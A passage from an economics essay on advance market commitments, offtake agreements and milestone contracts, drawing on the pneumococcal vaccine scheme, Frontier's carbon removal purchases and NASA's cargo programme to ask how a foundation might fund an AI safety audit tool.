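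Kremer and colleagues also find that a stricter contract would work even better. If the donor pays only when the supplier produces a set quantity, even a lone supplier can be brought to build as much capacity as the donor would build for itself. Paying for the factory directly would be simpler, but they point out that a company could take the money and then sell the factory or build a poor one.

### Hardware and software

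The capacity problem also applies to verification devices for AI chips. Suppose a foundation sets aside $60 million to add $300 to the price of each of the first 200,000 devices. A lone manufacturer could build a line that makes 20,000 devices a year and collect the full $60 million over ten years. If the foundation wanted 100,000 devices a year and limited each manufacturer's share of the fund to its share of that target, the same line would earn only $12 million from the fund.

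Promised capacity is of little use without orders, though. Until a law or treaty creates demand, a manufacturer would be unlikely to build a large production line for a guarantee to buy only 4.5 per cent of its output, so the foundation would have to guarantee much more than UNICEF did.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to software, because a supplier that rents its computing has a capacity cost, κ, close to zero. Kremer and colleagues prove that when capacity costs almost nothing and the product already exists, neither a plain subsidy nor one tied to promised supply leaves the donor better off than making no commitment. The supplier would build enough anyway. An audit tool that needs specialists to interpret its results is a partial exception, because the supplier has to hire and train them before the work arrives.

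The plain subsidy does work for an audit tool that nobody has built yet, because the developer still has a development cost to recover. The developer will go ahead if its expected profit without the fund, plus βF, covers that cost, so the fund affects the decision only through its size.

In the earlier example, the tool costs $20 million to develop and, ignoring the chance that it fails, leaves $48 million to divide once it works. A developer who expects to keep 30 per cent of that gets $14.4 million, which is $5.6 million less than the development cost. In the model, the fund would have to be $18.7 million to fill this gap, because the developer and the foundation also bargain over the subsidy and the developer keeps only 30 per cent of it. A contract that fixes the price beforehand, as the vaccine contracts did, leaves less to bargain over. If the developer kept the whole subsidy, $5.6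 million would be enough.

Speed is also less of a worry with software. A vaccine maker could collect its top-ups slowly because it expected the disease to still exist in ten years, whereas a software developer who fears replacement has good reason to sell quickly. In the model, a fund that loses value over time gives a manufacturer a similar reason to hurry. A foundation could use such a fund for hardware, but it would then penalize the manufacturer for delays that customers had caused.

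### Co-payments as a test of demand

Countries paid part of the base price. The poorest paid 20 cents a dose. Slightly richer countries started at 20 cents and paid 15 per cent more each year, and those about to lose Gavi's support worked up to the full $3.50 over five years. The amounts were small, but in Kremer and colleagues' model co-payments are important for products that don't exist yet.

In the model, a developer can skip the research and make a useless product that still meets the specification. The donor has a reason to buy it anyway, because the top-up money sits in a fund that pays out only when a sale takes place, so donor and developer both gain if they agree to a sale and divide the money. A developer who foresees this has less reason to do the research. If the country has to pay even a tiny amount of its own money, it will refuse a useless product and the top-up money will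 stay in the fund. Kremer and colleagues call this a "kill switch".

A product can also become useless after the contract is signed. For example, a malaria vaccine could work well but arrive after genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The same could easily happen to an AI safety tool, and auditors who no longer needed it would stop paying.

A buyer's willingness to pay shows only what that buyer wants. A health ministry wants fewer sick children, as donors do. An auditor hired by an AI company may prefer a tool that is quick to run and rarely finds anything embarrassing. Auditors' willingness to pay would show that the tool is convenient, but the foundation would still need its own evidence that the tool catches dangerous models.

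Co-payments can also put off buyers who would benefit. India, by far the most populous eligible country, didn't adopt the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping the 20-cent co-payment would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of vaccinated children by about 5 per cent, even if the money could have done a lot of good elsewhere. Full adoption in India would have raised the number by about 53 per cent. Nobody knows whether the co-payment kept India out, but the vaccine was already well understood, so there was little need for a co-payment as a test.

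### Supply, prices and the end of the fund

The contracts tied money to promised supply, but UNICEF decided how much supply to ask for. It asked for 60 million doses a year in the first round and left part of the forecast demand unfilled in later rounds to save money for new manufacturers. GSK and Pfizer promised exactly what UNICEF requested. GSK's plant in Singapore could make 300 million doses a year, ten times what the company promised in 2010, so factory size was not obviously the limit. This makes it hard to tell how well the capacity rule worked.

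Tail prices fell in steps, as Gavi's list of contracts shows:

| From | Supplier | Tail price |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | $3.50 |
| 2013 | GSK, new contract | $3.40 |
| 2014 | Pfizer, all contracts | $3.30 |
| 2017 | GSK, and Pfizer's four-dose vial | $3.05 |
| 2019 | Pfizer's four-dose vial | $2.90 |
| 2020 | Serum Institute's five-dose vial | $2.00 |

Pfizer's cut to $3.30 is the most useful example for anyone writing a contract, because Gavi obtained it by taking on volume risk. Gavi guaranteed the tail-price part of the payment on 80 per cent of Pfizer's contracted doses from 2013 to 2015. In exchange, Pfizer lowered its price on every remaining dose under its earlier contracts. A buyer confident of demand can make the same trade, but an AI safety funder who isn't should expect to pay more per unit.

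The Serum Institute entered the market in June 2020, ending the two Western companies' hold on it. Kremer and colleagues think the money UNICEF had held back may have encouraged the institute to enter, though the institute also received a lot of direct funding. They warn that when a product is still far from being developed, saving money for later entrants weakens the reward for being first. The audit tool is still that far off, and a developer who has to solve the research problem may be unwilling to share the fund with someone who copies the solution.

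The fund closed two days after the Serum Institute signed, when the donors moved the remaining money to a new fund for COVID-19 vaccines (Usher 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*). Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 Billion Pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* put the sum at $177.5 million, slightly less than the $187.5 million that Gavi's list of contracts implies.

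The original offer could have stayed open until the end of 2020, but Gavi had never promised to hold another round of bidding. Suppliers with contracts kept their shares, while a company still working on a vaccine had no enforceable claim. A foundation that wants developers to keep working towards a reserve has to make a binding commitment to keep it in place until a stated date.

### How much the scheme achieved

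By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. By 2018 it reached nearly half of the children in the eligible countries, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it had saved 700,000 lives by early 2020. UNICEF bought 139 million doses in 2020, according to Precision Vaccinations (2021), 14 per cent fewer than the year before and well short of the 200 million Gavi had planned for. Worldwide, 71 per cent of infants received all three doses in 2025, according to Secure PCV's *Historic Milestone*.

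The vaccine might have spread without the commitment. To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children. Gavi paid for the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period but without an advance market commitment. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in the eligible countries by coverage in the whole world and measured how quickly the ratio approached one. The ratio for the pneumococcal vaccine reached one almost five years sooner. They estimate that 67 million fewer children would have been immunised at the rotavirus vaccine's pace.

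Relying on a single other vaccine weakens the comparison, though the researchers had reasonable grounds for ruling out five more. Three were old, one had little use in rich countries and one was for older children. Snyder and colleagues had already pointed out that a change in funding priorities and early safety concerns may have delayed the rotavirus vaccine. The pneumococcal scheme also had $1.5 billion of its own, so part of the five years may be due to the extra money rather than the form of the contract.

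Snyder and colleagues say that an earlier comparison also can't separate the effect of the commitment from the effect of the money. The first pneumococcal vaccine took nine years to get from rich countries to any eligible country, while the versions bought under the commitment reached both almost simultaneously.

Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows what would have happened without the scheme. They argue that the vaccine was such good value, at about $83 for each year of healthy life saved, that the scheme was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped things up. This is a fair defence of spending the money on vaccines, but it gives much less support to using the same contract for AI tools, whose benefits nobody can yet measure in this way.

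### The argument over price and secrecy

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, the scheme's most persistent critic, accepts in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) that the scheme increased supply, but argues that it paid two large companies more than they needed. Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the fund. The Serum Institute's executive director recalled predicting that most of the money would go to big companies, with "maybe a few crumbs left for us". Pfizer and GSK cut their prices by only about 15 per cent over a decade, and countries that lose Gavi's support may struggle to pay the reduced price.

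MSF blames the price on secrecy about production costs. The designers lacked reliable cost data, and MSF thinks that with better information they could have set the cap below $3.50 and still attracted manufacturers. It wants future schemes to require companies to disclose their costs.

The designers don't dispute that they lacked information. Kremer and colleagues recall that the expert group struggled to narrow the range of plausible costs even after interviewing companies and consultants. Their main reply is that the relevant figure is the reservation price, not the cost of making a dose. The reservation price could be a lot higher, because the top-ups might not cover the full cost of the factory and because a low price for poor countries could lead richer ones to demand discounts. They add that setting the price too low would have been far worse than setting it too high, and that in 2019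 poorer countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose and the US government $137.

Both companies took part in the commitment, although one probably had much higher costs than the other, and both kept supplying as the price fell to $2.90. At least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start, which supports part of MSF's case.

MSF's other complaints are harder to reconcile. It criticises the scheme for doing too little to attract new manufacturers, and for shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF attributes the shortages to low forecasts and to companies that built only enough capacity to fill their contracts. But UNICEF had kept those contracts small partly to leave room for new manufacturers. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that offering the full amount sooner could have brought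 greater health benefits.

MSF has the stronger argument on secrecy. A company had to disclose its costs only if it asked to raise its price by more than inflation, and the committee kept the figures confidential. The reply about reservation prices does not justify withholding the costs from buyers once the contracts were running, when they could have used them to bargain for the next round. An AI safety funder could ask for cost records from the first payment, but it would have to do so before signing, because a developer with a guaranteed price has little reason to agree later.

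## Frontier's falling price per ton

The vaccine donors offered every manufacturer the same price and knew little about their costs. Frontier, the carbon removal buyer, agrees on a separate price with each supplier after reviewing the supplier's performance data and cost analysis (Frontier, *Apply for offtake*).

Frontier calls itself an advance market commitment. Like the vaccine scheme, it began with a pledge, in this case $1 billion by 2030, and invited companies to apply. But each purchase is an offtake agreement with a single supplier. According to Frontier's *AB 1305 Disclosure*, Stripe owns Frontier, Frontier chooses the suppliers and negotiates the terms, and the companies that pledged the money sign as buyers. A supplier therefore depends on those companies staying solvent and honoring the agreements.

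### What the buyer pays, and when

Frontier published its standard contract in 2024, partly to save other buyers time. Its own contracts had become very complicated, and having one lawyer rewrite them cut negotiations from six months to two, according to Trellis' *Here’s the contract Stripe, Shopify, Meta and Alphabet use for carbon removal* (2024).

Frontier's current *Offtake agreement template* (2025) centres on a schedule that sets the number of tons the buyer will take each year and that year's price per ton. Each ton is a metric ton of carbon dioxide removed from the atmosphere and stored for at least 1,000 years. A ton counts as delivered, and the buyer owes payment for it, only after an independent verifier has confirmed it and a registry has recorded it.

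The buyer also pays for verification, up to a yearly cap, as long as the supplier delivers some tons, however few. It doesn't have to cover costs the supplier caused by giving inaccurate information. This split seems sensible because verification protects the buyer, and a supplier paying for it would be tempted to choose the cheapest kind. For the same reason, a foundation buying the audit tool could pay for the planted-fault tests.

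The rules for measuring a ton can change during the contract. If the registry recommends a change and the buyer's representative approves it, the supplier has to use its best efforts to adopt it within 30 days, at its own expense. Tons already sent for verification stay under the old rules. This arrangement would suit an audit tool better than the vaccine scheme's rule against tightening the specification, but the developer would want a limit on the cost of each change.

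The price of a ton depends on the year the supplier delivers it. If a ton due in 2026 arrives in 2028, the buyer pays the 2028 price unless the two sides agreed otherwise. A falling price therefore also penalizes late delivery, whereas slow sales only delayed a vaccine maker's top-ups.

### Charm's price, reconstructed

The best-documented falling price is that of Charm Industrial, a San Francisco company that heats crop waste without oxygen to make an oil and injects it deep underground. In May 2023, Frontier (2023) announced that its buyers would pay Charm $53 million to remove 112,000 tons between 2024 and 2030, an average of $473 a ton. The price would fall by at least 37 per cent over those years and perhaps by 75 per cent, depending on Charm's plans for growth and on government incentives. The price covers measurement as well as removal. Charm had to pass several project stages before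 it could deliver, including a test of its equipment's performance.

Frontier has not published the yearly prices, but they can be roughly estimated from the $473 average and the 37 per cent fall. If the price falls by the same amount each year and Charm delivers 16,000 tons every year, the average is halfway between the 2024 and 2030 prices. The 2030 price is 63 per cent of the 2024 price, so the average is 81.5 per cent of the 2024 price. That gives about $580 in 2024 and $366 in 2030, a drop of about $36 a year. Charm would receive $9.3 million for its first 16,000 tons and $5.9 million for its last.

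The assumptions matter quite a lot:

| Assumption | 2024 price | 2030 price | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal volumes, 37 per cent fall | $581 | $366 | $53 million |
| Volumes growing from 4,000 to 28,000 tons a year, 37 per cent fall | $628 | $396 | $53 million |
| Equal volumes, same starting price, 75 per cent fall | $581 | $145 | $41 million |

The growing volumes are more realistic for a company still building its machines. Because the company sells so few tons at the early prices, those prices have to be higher to produce the same average.

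Frontier's price falls gradually by date, whether or not the supplier has recovered its investment, while the vaccine price dropped once a supplier had used up its top-ups.

### A bet on the learning curve

For many products, the cost of a unit tends to fall by a roughly constant share each time total output to date doubles, as manufacturers gain practice. This pattern is called a learning curve, and the share is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, a unit that costs $100 now will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three. After n doublings, the cost is the starting cost multiplied by (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the learning rate.

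Charm had removed 6,160 tons when it signed. Another 112,000 would take its total to about 118,000, which is 4.3 doublings. It would need a learning rate of about 10 per cent to cut its costs by 37 per cent over those doublings. A 75 per cent cut would need a rate of about 28 per cent, although government incentives could supply part of that reduction. Sales to other customers would add doublings and make either target easier to reach.

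Suppose that Charm's cost in 2024 was exactly the reconstructed price of $581, so that it began with no profit and no loss. The table shows its position on the last ton, which sells for $366:

| Learning rate | Cost of the last ton | Result for Charm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $467 | Loses $101 |
| About 10 per cent | $366 | Breaks even |
| 20 per cent | $224 | Gains $142 |

Nobody knew in 2023 which row would turn out to be right. Frontier's *Charm Industrial* gives reasons for optimism. The company plans to build tens of thousands of small machines rather than a few large plants, which may allow it to learn faster. The same page lists what has to go right, including running the machines efficiently on farms and finding enough customers. The last condition matters because a schedule fixed by date is a bet on how quickly output doubles as well as on the learning rate. If customers are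 slow to appear, the price will fall on schedule before the cost does.

A contract could avoid the bet on volume by tying the price to the supplier's total output, with the price falling at 20,000 tons, again at 40,000, and so on. The supplier would then have less reason to hurry.

If costs fall faster than expected, the buyer pays more than it needed to and the supplier keeps the difference. If they fall more slowly, the supplier loses money on every ton it delivers late in the contract. Buyers can reduce their risk of overpaying by committing to fewer tons and taking options on the rest. Heirloom, which captures carbon dioxide directly from the air, announced that it had sold 26,900 tons for $26.6 million, with options for the buyers to purchase more from later projects at lower prices. Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste underground, agreed to similar options, according to Bioenergy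 Insight's *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep*. A buyer with an option can wait to see whether the lower price is still attractive, but it may get nothing from the option if the supplier can't afford to build the later project.

Learning curves are a poor guide to the running cost of software, which can fall sharply after a redesign, as it did for Anthropic's misuse classifiers, or rise with each new model. A falling price can still make sense for the audit tool, because most of its cost is development, and the price can fall once the developer has recovered that cost. A price schedule based on recovering development costs doesn't need a forecast of how fast computing will get cheaper.

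### When the supplier sells to someone else for less

Buyers who commit early worry that a later customer will get a better deal. Under Frontier's template, if the supplier sells or agrees to sell tons to anyone else for less, the price in Frontier's contract automatically drops to match. When it signs, the supplier must also disclose any cheaper offtake agreement from the previous 12 months. If it breaks the rule, it must refund the difference.

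The clause lowers the price only for the years that the cheaper deal covers. It doesn't apply if the other customer has committed to a materially larger volume, so a supplier can still offer bulk discounts. In an optional version, it stops applying once the supplier has raised the money to build the whole project. That is probably meant to help lenders, who want to know how much revenue will come in before they finance a plant.

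Suppose a supplier owes Frontier's buyers 16,000 tons this year at $473 a ton and has 2,000 tons left over. Frontier's buyers have the right to buy a share of any surplus first, but they decline. Another customer offers $400 a ton, or $800,000. If the supplier accepts, the price of the 16,000 tons drops by $73 a ton, and the supplier loses about $1.2 million on them. It will refuse, even if the leftover tons cost it nothing to produce.

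The clause guarantees that Frontier's buyers pay no more than other buyers of their size, but it can also stop smaller customers from getting a discount. It does little for buyers when costs fall faster than expected, because a supplier can keep the whole saving as long as it doesn't lower its price for anyone else.

This clause could do real damage when applied to an audit tool. Each extra customer costs the developer little, and cheap access for universities and small auditors would be good for safety. But selling a university a licence for a token fee would cut the foundation's price to that fee for as long as the licence ran. A foundation that wants this protection should probably limit it to sales to the large AI companies, which can afford the full price.

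### Late and missing tons

Carbon removal projects often produce less than planned. The template sets a yearly target for the whole project and gives the buyer a fixed share of it. If the target is 40,000 tons and the buyer has contracted for 16,000, its share is 40 per cent. If the project produces only 25,000 tons, the supplier can deliver 10,000 to this buyer without breaching the contract. The supplier must explain the shortfall in writing and, if asked, make reasonable efforts to fix it, for example by proposing larger quantities in later years, which the buyer can refuse.

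The supplier must deliver a minimum quantity. The two sides can define it as a percentage of the total, due within the first two years, or as a set number of tons in each of the first three. If the supplier delivers less, the buyer can end the contract.

Frontier's offtake template gives the buyer little recourse beyond leaving the contract. Suppliers don't have to put up collateral or make up missing tons by buying them elsewhere, as renewable energy developers often do, according to Latitude Media's *What to know about Frontier’s carbon removal offtake template* (2024). Hannah Bebbington, Frontier's head of deployment, told Latitude that it was "inevitable that some technologies will not work" and that heavy penalties would put off entrepreneurs and lenders. She expects contracts to get tougher as the market grows. CDR.fyi's *Open Standard Carbon Removal Offtake Agreement (OSCAR) Guidebook*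 (2025), written for the whole industry, recommends similar tolerance for immature technologies through flexible schedules, longer development periods and an explicit acceptance of shortfalls.

A supplier that is going to miss the date for meeting the contract's initial conditions can also extend it once, by up to six months, just by proposing the extension and explaining the delay. If the contract sets a date for starting commercial operation, the supplier can extend that date once on the same terms. After that, the buyer can refuse more time and end the contract.

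Lenient terms could tempt a supplier to fail on purpose. If the market price rose above the contract price, a supplier could deliver too little, wait for the buyer to leave and then sell to someone else. The template therefore gives the buyer a right of first offer. For 18 months after such a termination, a supplier that wants to sell tons from the same project has to offer the old buyer its share first, up to the undelivered quantity. The price is the lower of the old contract price and the price the supplier plans to offer the new customer.

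That right doesn't help the buyer when the supplier stops because its costs are too high. Together, the terms give the supplier something close to an option. It can deliver and keep the extra profit if its costs fall quickly, and if they don't, it can let deliveries slide until the buyer ends the contract and lose only what it has already spent. That loss can still bankrupt the supplier, but the buyer will tend to receive tons only when they turn out to be cheap to make.

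A carbon buyer can tolerate missing tons because it has paid nothing for them and can spend the money on another supplier. A missed delivery is harder on a foundation that needs an audit tool that works on next year's models, because it would keep its money but lose a year. The vaccine contracts were much stricter, but they covered proven products and large companies.

### When the buyer breaks its promise

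A fixed price is supposed to protect the supplier from hold-up. Frontier's template does this well once a project is running, because the buyer must take each verified ton, up to the contracted quantity, at the scheduled price. Bebbington told Latitude Media that limiting the buyer's grounds for termination stops the buyer from backing out, which lenders care about. If the supplier defaults, a lender can also take over the contract and bring in another company to run the project.

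The protection is weaker while the supplier is still building. The template limits what each side can owe the other for breaking the contract:

| | Before commercial operation | After commercial operation |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier owes at most | A percentage of the contract's total value, left blank for negotiation | The contract's total value |
| Buyer owes at most, if it fails to pay | The missed payment | The missed payment |
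| Buyer owes at most, for any other breach | $100,000, open to negotiation | Whatever it has yet to pay over the rest of the contract |

In a contract as large as Charm's, the buyer's maximum liability for abandoning the deal would rise from $100,000 to as much as $53 million on the day the project started operating. The supplier has spent most of its money by then. These limits don't apply to wilful misconduct, and the supplier can ask arbitrators to make the buyer honour the contract instead of paying damages. A buyer that walked away could therefore owe much more than $100,000, but the supplier would have to win its case first.

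This gap would matter more to the developer of an audit tool. In the earlier example, the developer would spend $20 million before delivering anything, so a limit of $100,000 during development would leave it almost as exposed as if the foundation had only expressed interest. The developer should ask for a limit that grows with its spending.

Replacement risk falls mostly on the buyer. If someone invents a much cheaper way to remove carbon in 2028, Frontier's buyers still have to pay the old suppliers the agreed price for every ton they deliver. The buyers lose only money, because an expensive ton does as much for the climate as a cheap one. If an audit tool stops working on new models, a foundation with the same contract could be paying for audits that no longer find anything. To avoid this, the foundation would need to require the tool to pass its tests again on each new generation of models,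 which would shift the replacement risk to the developer.

### Small orders paid in advance

Some companies can't afford to build anything without money upfront, so Frontier offers them prepurchases, which are small orders that buyers pay for in advance. In its call for proposals, Frontier (2024) offered $500,000 upfront for a prepurchase, compared with roughly $10 million to $50 million on delivery for an offtake. Buyers don't get their money back if the company fails, and in that respect a prepurchase is much closer to a grant than to a committed purchase.

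Prepurchases make up little of the money Frontier's buyers commit, but they give Frontier evidence about a company before it signs a large contract. In 2025 the buyers contracted $264 million of carbon removal, all but about $10 million of it through offtakes. Vaulted Deep had delivered all 1,666 tons of its prepurchase by the time it won a $58.3 million offtake for 152,480 tons. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns wet waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns, had delivered more than half of its prepurchase when it signed a $44.2 million contract for 122,000 tons, according to Frontier (2025).

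In a January letter to its buyers, Frontier (2025) reported that about three-quarters of the companies with offtakes had started with a prepurchase. This figure doesn't show how many prepurchases never led to an offtake, which a funder copying the idea would want to know.

AI safety funders could use prepurchases in the same way. A foundation could pay several teams in advance for a few audits each, see whose tool finds the planted faults, and then negotiate a large contract with the best team. By then it would have some idea of what an audit costs to run.

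### Deliveries up to October 2026

By October 2026, Frontier's suppliers had delivered 91,837 of the 1,835,427 tons they had contracted to remove, according to Frontier's *Progress*. The contracts are worth $679 million, or about $370 a ton on average.

Suppliers have delivered 5 per cent of the total, partly because it includes tons that they don't have to deliver until 2030 or later, and 243,300 tons that buyers contracted for only after November 2025. A supplier may take three years after signing to make its first delivery. Some methods also have a built-in delay. Lithos, which spreads crushed basalt on farmland, can't count a ton until the rock has weathered and someone has sampled the field.

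The fair comparison would be with the tons due by October 2026, but Frontier doesn't publish that figure. Three contracts that began in 2024, with Charm, Vaulted Deep and Lithos, allow a rough estimate. Lithos's contract is for 154,240 tons at a total of $57.1 million, with deliveries up to 2028 (Frontier, 2023). At an even pace, the three companies would have removed around 230,000 tons by the end of September 2026, two and a half times what all of Frontier's suppliers have removed together. The comparison is harsh because new factories don't usually start at full speed, but it does suggest that deliveries are well behind.

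In a January letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) wrote that many companies had delivered late or fallen short of their contracted volumes in 2025. The causes were delays in verification, trouble keeping equipment working as companies grew, and long waits for underground storage.

The letter doesn't name the companies, but Lithos must have been well behind its original plan. When the deal was signed, Latitude Media reported that Lithos expected to deliver more than half of its tons, at least 77,000, in the first two years. In November 2025, near the end of the second year, all of Frontier's suppliers together had delivered only about 28,000 tons. Lithos spread 300,000 tons of rock in 2024, which Frontier expected to eventually remove 75,000 tons of carbon dioxide. A company paid on delivery has to pay for the rock and the spreading first, then finance itself until the tons are delivered.

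Vaulted Deep delivered 12,000 tons in 2024, more than any other company in the field. Its contract calls for an average of 38,000 a year. Charm injected 2,500 tons of oil in 2024 and had eight machines running around the clock by year's end.

No Frontier offtake appears to have been publicly renegotiated or cancelled. The template lets buyers announce missed deliveries and revised timetables, but the two sides can also change the yearly quantities privately, so outsiders may never learn how many of the original schedules were kept.

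The clearest failure in the industry was Running Tide, which sank plant material in the ocean and had sold to two of Frontier's founders, Stripe and Shopify. Trellis' *Deals with Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe fail to keep carbon removal startup* reported that the company announced in June 2024 that it was closing. It had signed 25 customers and had raised $54 million from investors. Its chief executive blamed the lack of demand in a voluntary market. Nothing suggests that it had a Frontier offtake, so its closure isn't evidence against that type of contract. It does show that well-known customers won't keep a supplier in business if their orders are too small to attract further investment.

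Suppliers delivered 63,800 tons between November 2025 and October 2026, more than twice the total for all previous years. In 2025 they began building projects that should be able to remove 1.4 million tons a year if they are completed.

It is hard to say how much of this Frontier caused, because carbon removal has no obvious counterpart to the rotavirus vaccine to compare it with. Frontier points out that it was the first offtake customer for nine of its first eleven offtake suppliers. In its anonymous survey of suppliers, 97 per cent of founders said that Frontier had sped up their company's progress. But founders have an incentive to credit a buyer that has paid them and might pay them again, so their answers are not the most reliable evidence.

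### Contracts that run to 2040

In June 2026 Frontier's buyers committed another $915 million, which took the total to $1.8 billion. The new money will go into about 10 to 15 offtakes lasting eight to ten years, with deliveries as late as 2040, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). The long contracts are meant to help commercial-scale plants get financing, since a four-year purchase commitment does little to reassure a lender that expects repayment over a decade.

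A longer contract is a bigger bet on costs, because errors in the estimated learning rate compound. Suppose a buyer expects costs to fall by 20 per cent with each doubling, but they fall by 15 per cent. After four doublings, the true cost is 27 per cent higher than the buyer expected. After eight, it is 62 per cent higher.

A steeply falling price would suit a large plant badly unless the early payments were high enough to pay off much of the construction. Most of the cost of a ton from such a plant comes from building it, and that cost is fixed once the plant opens. Whatever the builders learn makes only the next plant cheaper. A falling price suits Charm better because it can keep replacing small machines with better ones. Frontier hasn't published the price schedules it will use in the new contracts.

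Frontier's long-term cost forecasts are wide, and they have changed. In the June announcement, it put the eventual cost of methods like Charm's at $60 to $200 a ton and of capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air at $200 to $300. The second range is entirely above the $100 a ton that Frontier has used as its standard for affordability at scale. In January, Frontier was increasingly confident that piles of crushed rock could remove carbon for less than $80 a ton, but by June its estimate was $80 to $120. Frontier has examined more than 500 companies and its forecasts are still this uncertain, so a foundation might badly misjudge the cost of a safety tool ten years ahead.

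The contracts also have no equivalent of the vaccine scheme's tail price, so the supplier can charge what it likes when an offtake ends. Frontier is relying on governments to take over as customers, and it will favour projects in places that have passed, or are likely to pass, laws that pay for carbon removal. A foundation that used the same structure for an audit tool would have to work out who would buy the tool afterwards, and could add a tail price to the offtake agreement.

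The new money comes from buyers including Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and Anthropic. So at least one developer of the most capable AI models has already joined a long-term commitment to buy a product that barely exists in commercial quantities, at prices it must help set years ahead.

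## Payment by milestone

A supplier with an offtake agreement has to finance all its work before the first delivery. A milestone contract lets the developer get paid sooner. The buyer and the developer divide the work into stages and agree in advance on a test for each stage, a fixed sum the buyer pays if the developer passes, and the buyer's right to stop. Charm also had to pass project stages before delivering carbon removal, but its buyers paid only for delivered tons. As under any fixed price, the developer bears the cost risk, but the two sides share the technical risk.

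### A two-stage example

In the earlier example, the audit tool costs $20 million to develop and has a 50 per cent chance of working. Suppose development starts with a prototype, which costs $5 million and has an 80 per cent chance of passing its test. If it passes, the full version costs another $15 million and has a 62.5 per cent chance of working, so the overall chance is still 50 per cent.

Splitting the work saves money even if the foundation pays only for a finished tool. The prototype fails one time in five, and the developer can then stop before spending the $15 million. That cuts its expected spending from $20 million to $17 million. Because the developer succeeds half the time, it must earn $34 million above running costs from a success to break even. Its reservation price therefore falls from $210,000 to $180,000 per audit.

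Under a milestone contract, the foundation could pay $6.25 million when the prototype passes and $24 million when the full version works. Each payment just covers the cost of its own stage, allowing for the chance of failure. The foundation expects to pay $17 million under either contract, but the risks fall differently:

| Outcome | Chance | Foundation pays on delivery | Foundation pays by milestone | Developer's result, paid on delivery | Developer's result, paid by milestone |
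|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype fails | 20% | $0 | $0 | Loses $5m | Loses $5m |
| Prototype passes, full version fails | 30% | $0 | $6.25m | Loses $20m | Loses $13.75m |
| Tool works | 50% | $34m | $30.25m | Gains $14m | Gains $10.25m |

With milestones, the foundation has a 30 per cent chance of paying $6.25 million and getting no tool. In return, it pays $3.75 million less for a tool that works, and the developer's worst loss shrinks by almost a third. If the prototype fails its test, the developer still bears the whole loss.

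Milestone payments also reduce the amount the developer has to raise. If it is paid on delivery, it needs $20 million from investors. With milestones, it needs $5 million for the prototype and, once the first payment arrives, another $8.75 million for the full version. If each stage takes a year and investors want a return of 25 per cent a year, the foundation's expected bill is $22.8 million with payment on delivery and about $21.3 million with milestones. Paying early costs the foundation perhaps $0.3 million in lost interest, so milestones still save it more than $1 million.

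### The right to stop

A developer whose prototype fails will usually stop without being told to, so the buyer's right to stop matters more when the prototype passes but the buyer no longer wants the tool.

Suppose an AI company releases a free equivalent during the first year. If the foundation has promised to pay on delivery, the developer will go on to spend $15 million on a duplicate, and the foundation will owe $34 million if it works. If the foundation can stop after the first stage, it pays $6.25 million. With a 25 per cent chance of such a release, the right to stop saves the foundation $3 million on average.

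The foundation's right to stop after a milestone costs the developer little as long as each payment covers the cost of its own stage. If the developer accepts a low first payment in the hope of a generous second one, the foundation can threaten to stop unless the second price comes down.

The reason for stopping should also affect what the buyer owes. According to Boeing's *Form 10-K* (2026), when the US government ends a contract for its own convenience, it generally pays for completed work and some of the costs of closing down. If the contractor has defaulted, the government generally pays only for work it has accepted, and it can charge the contractor the extra cost of buying elsewhere. A foundation that changes its mind should probably pay the developer something for a half-finished stage, but a developer that fails a test has no such claim.

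### Cargo for the space station

NASA used milestone payments when it sought a replacement for the Space Shuttle to supply the International Space Station. Under its cargo development programme, COTS, it agreed in 2006 to pay SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million. The milestones included design reviews, tests and demonstration flights. When NASA and the company agreed that a milestone had been met, NASA paid a sum set in advance.

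The main public account is *Commercial Cargo* (2013), an audit by NASA's inspector general. Rocketplane Kistler missed several financial and technical milestones, and NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after spending $32.1 million, about 16 per cent of the agreement's total. In February 2008 NASA replaced the company with Orbital Sciences, under an agreement worth up to $170 million. NASA could end the first agreement cheaply because it had paid for only the early stages and another company was willing to take over.

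SpaceX and Orbital each put up more than half of their development costs. Both promised to demonstrate a delivery in under three years, though NASA officials said such work usually takes five or six. SpaceX finished in May 2012, nearly three years late, and Orbital was at least 33 months late when the auditors reported. The delays cost the companies money, because neither could collect its final payment until it flew, but they also kept NASA waiting.

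In the 2011 fiscal year, NASA added milestones worth $118 million to each agreement, which raised SpaceX's total by 42 per cent to $396 million and Orbital's by 69 per cent to $288 million. One of Orbital's new milestones was a test flight of its rocket without the spacecraft. An extra test can be well worth buying, but adding milestones is also an easy way to raise a fixed price.

In December 2008, long before either company had reached the station, NASA also signed fixed-price contracts for 20 deliveries, 12 by SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight by Orbital for $1.9 billion. These contracts resemble offtake agreements and gave both companies a customer after development, but they also weakened the protection NASA had under the milestones.

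Orbital's delivery contract divided the price of each mission into ten payments. The first seven, worth 70 per cent, were for building the rocket and spacecraft. Only the last three depended on the launch. NASA had tied the schedule to planned launch dates and was slow to change it when development slipped. By May 2013 Orbital had collected 70 per cent of the price of its first three missions and 40 to 50 per cent of the next two, before it had flown to the station.

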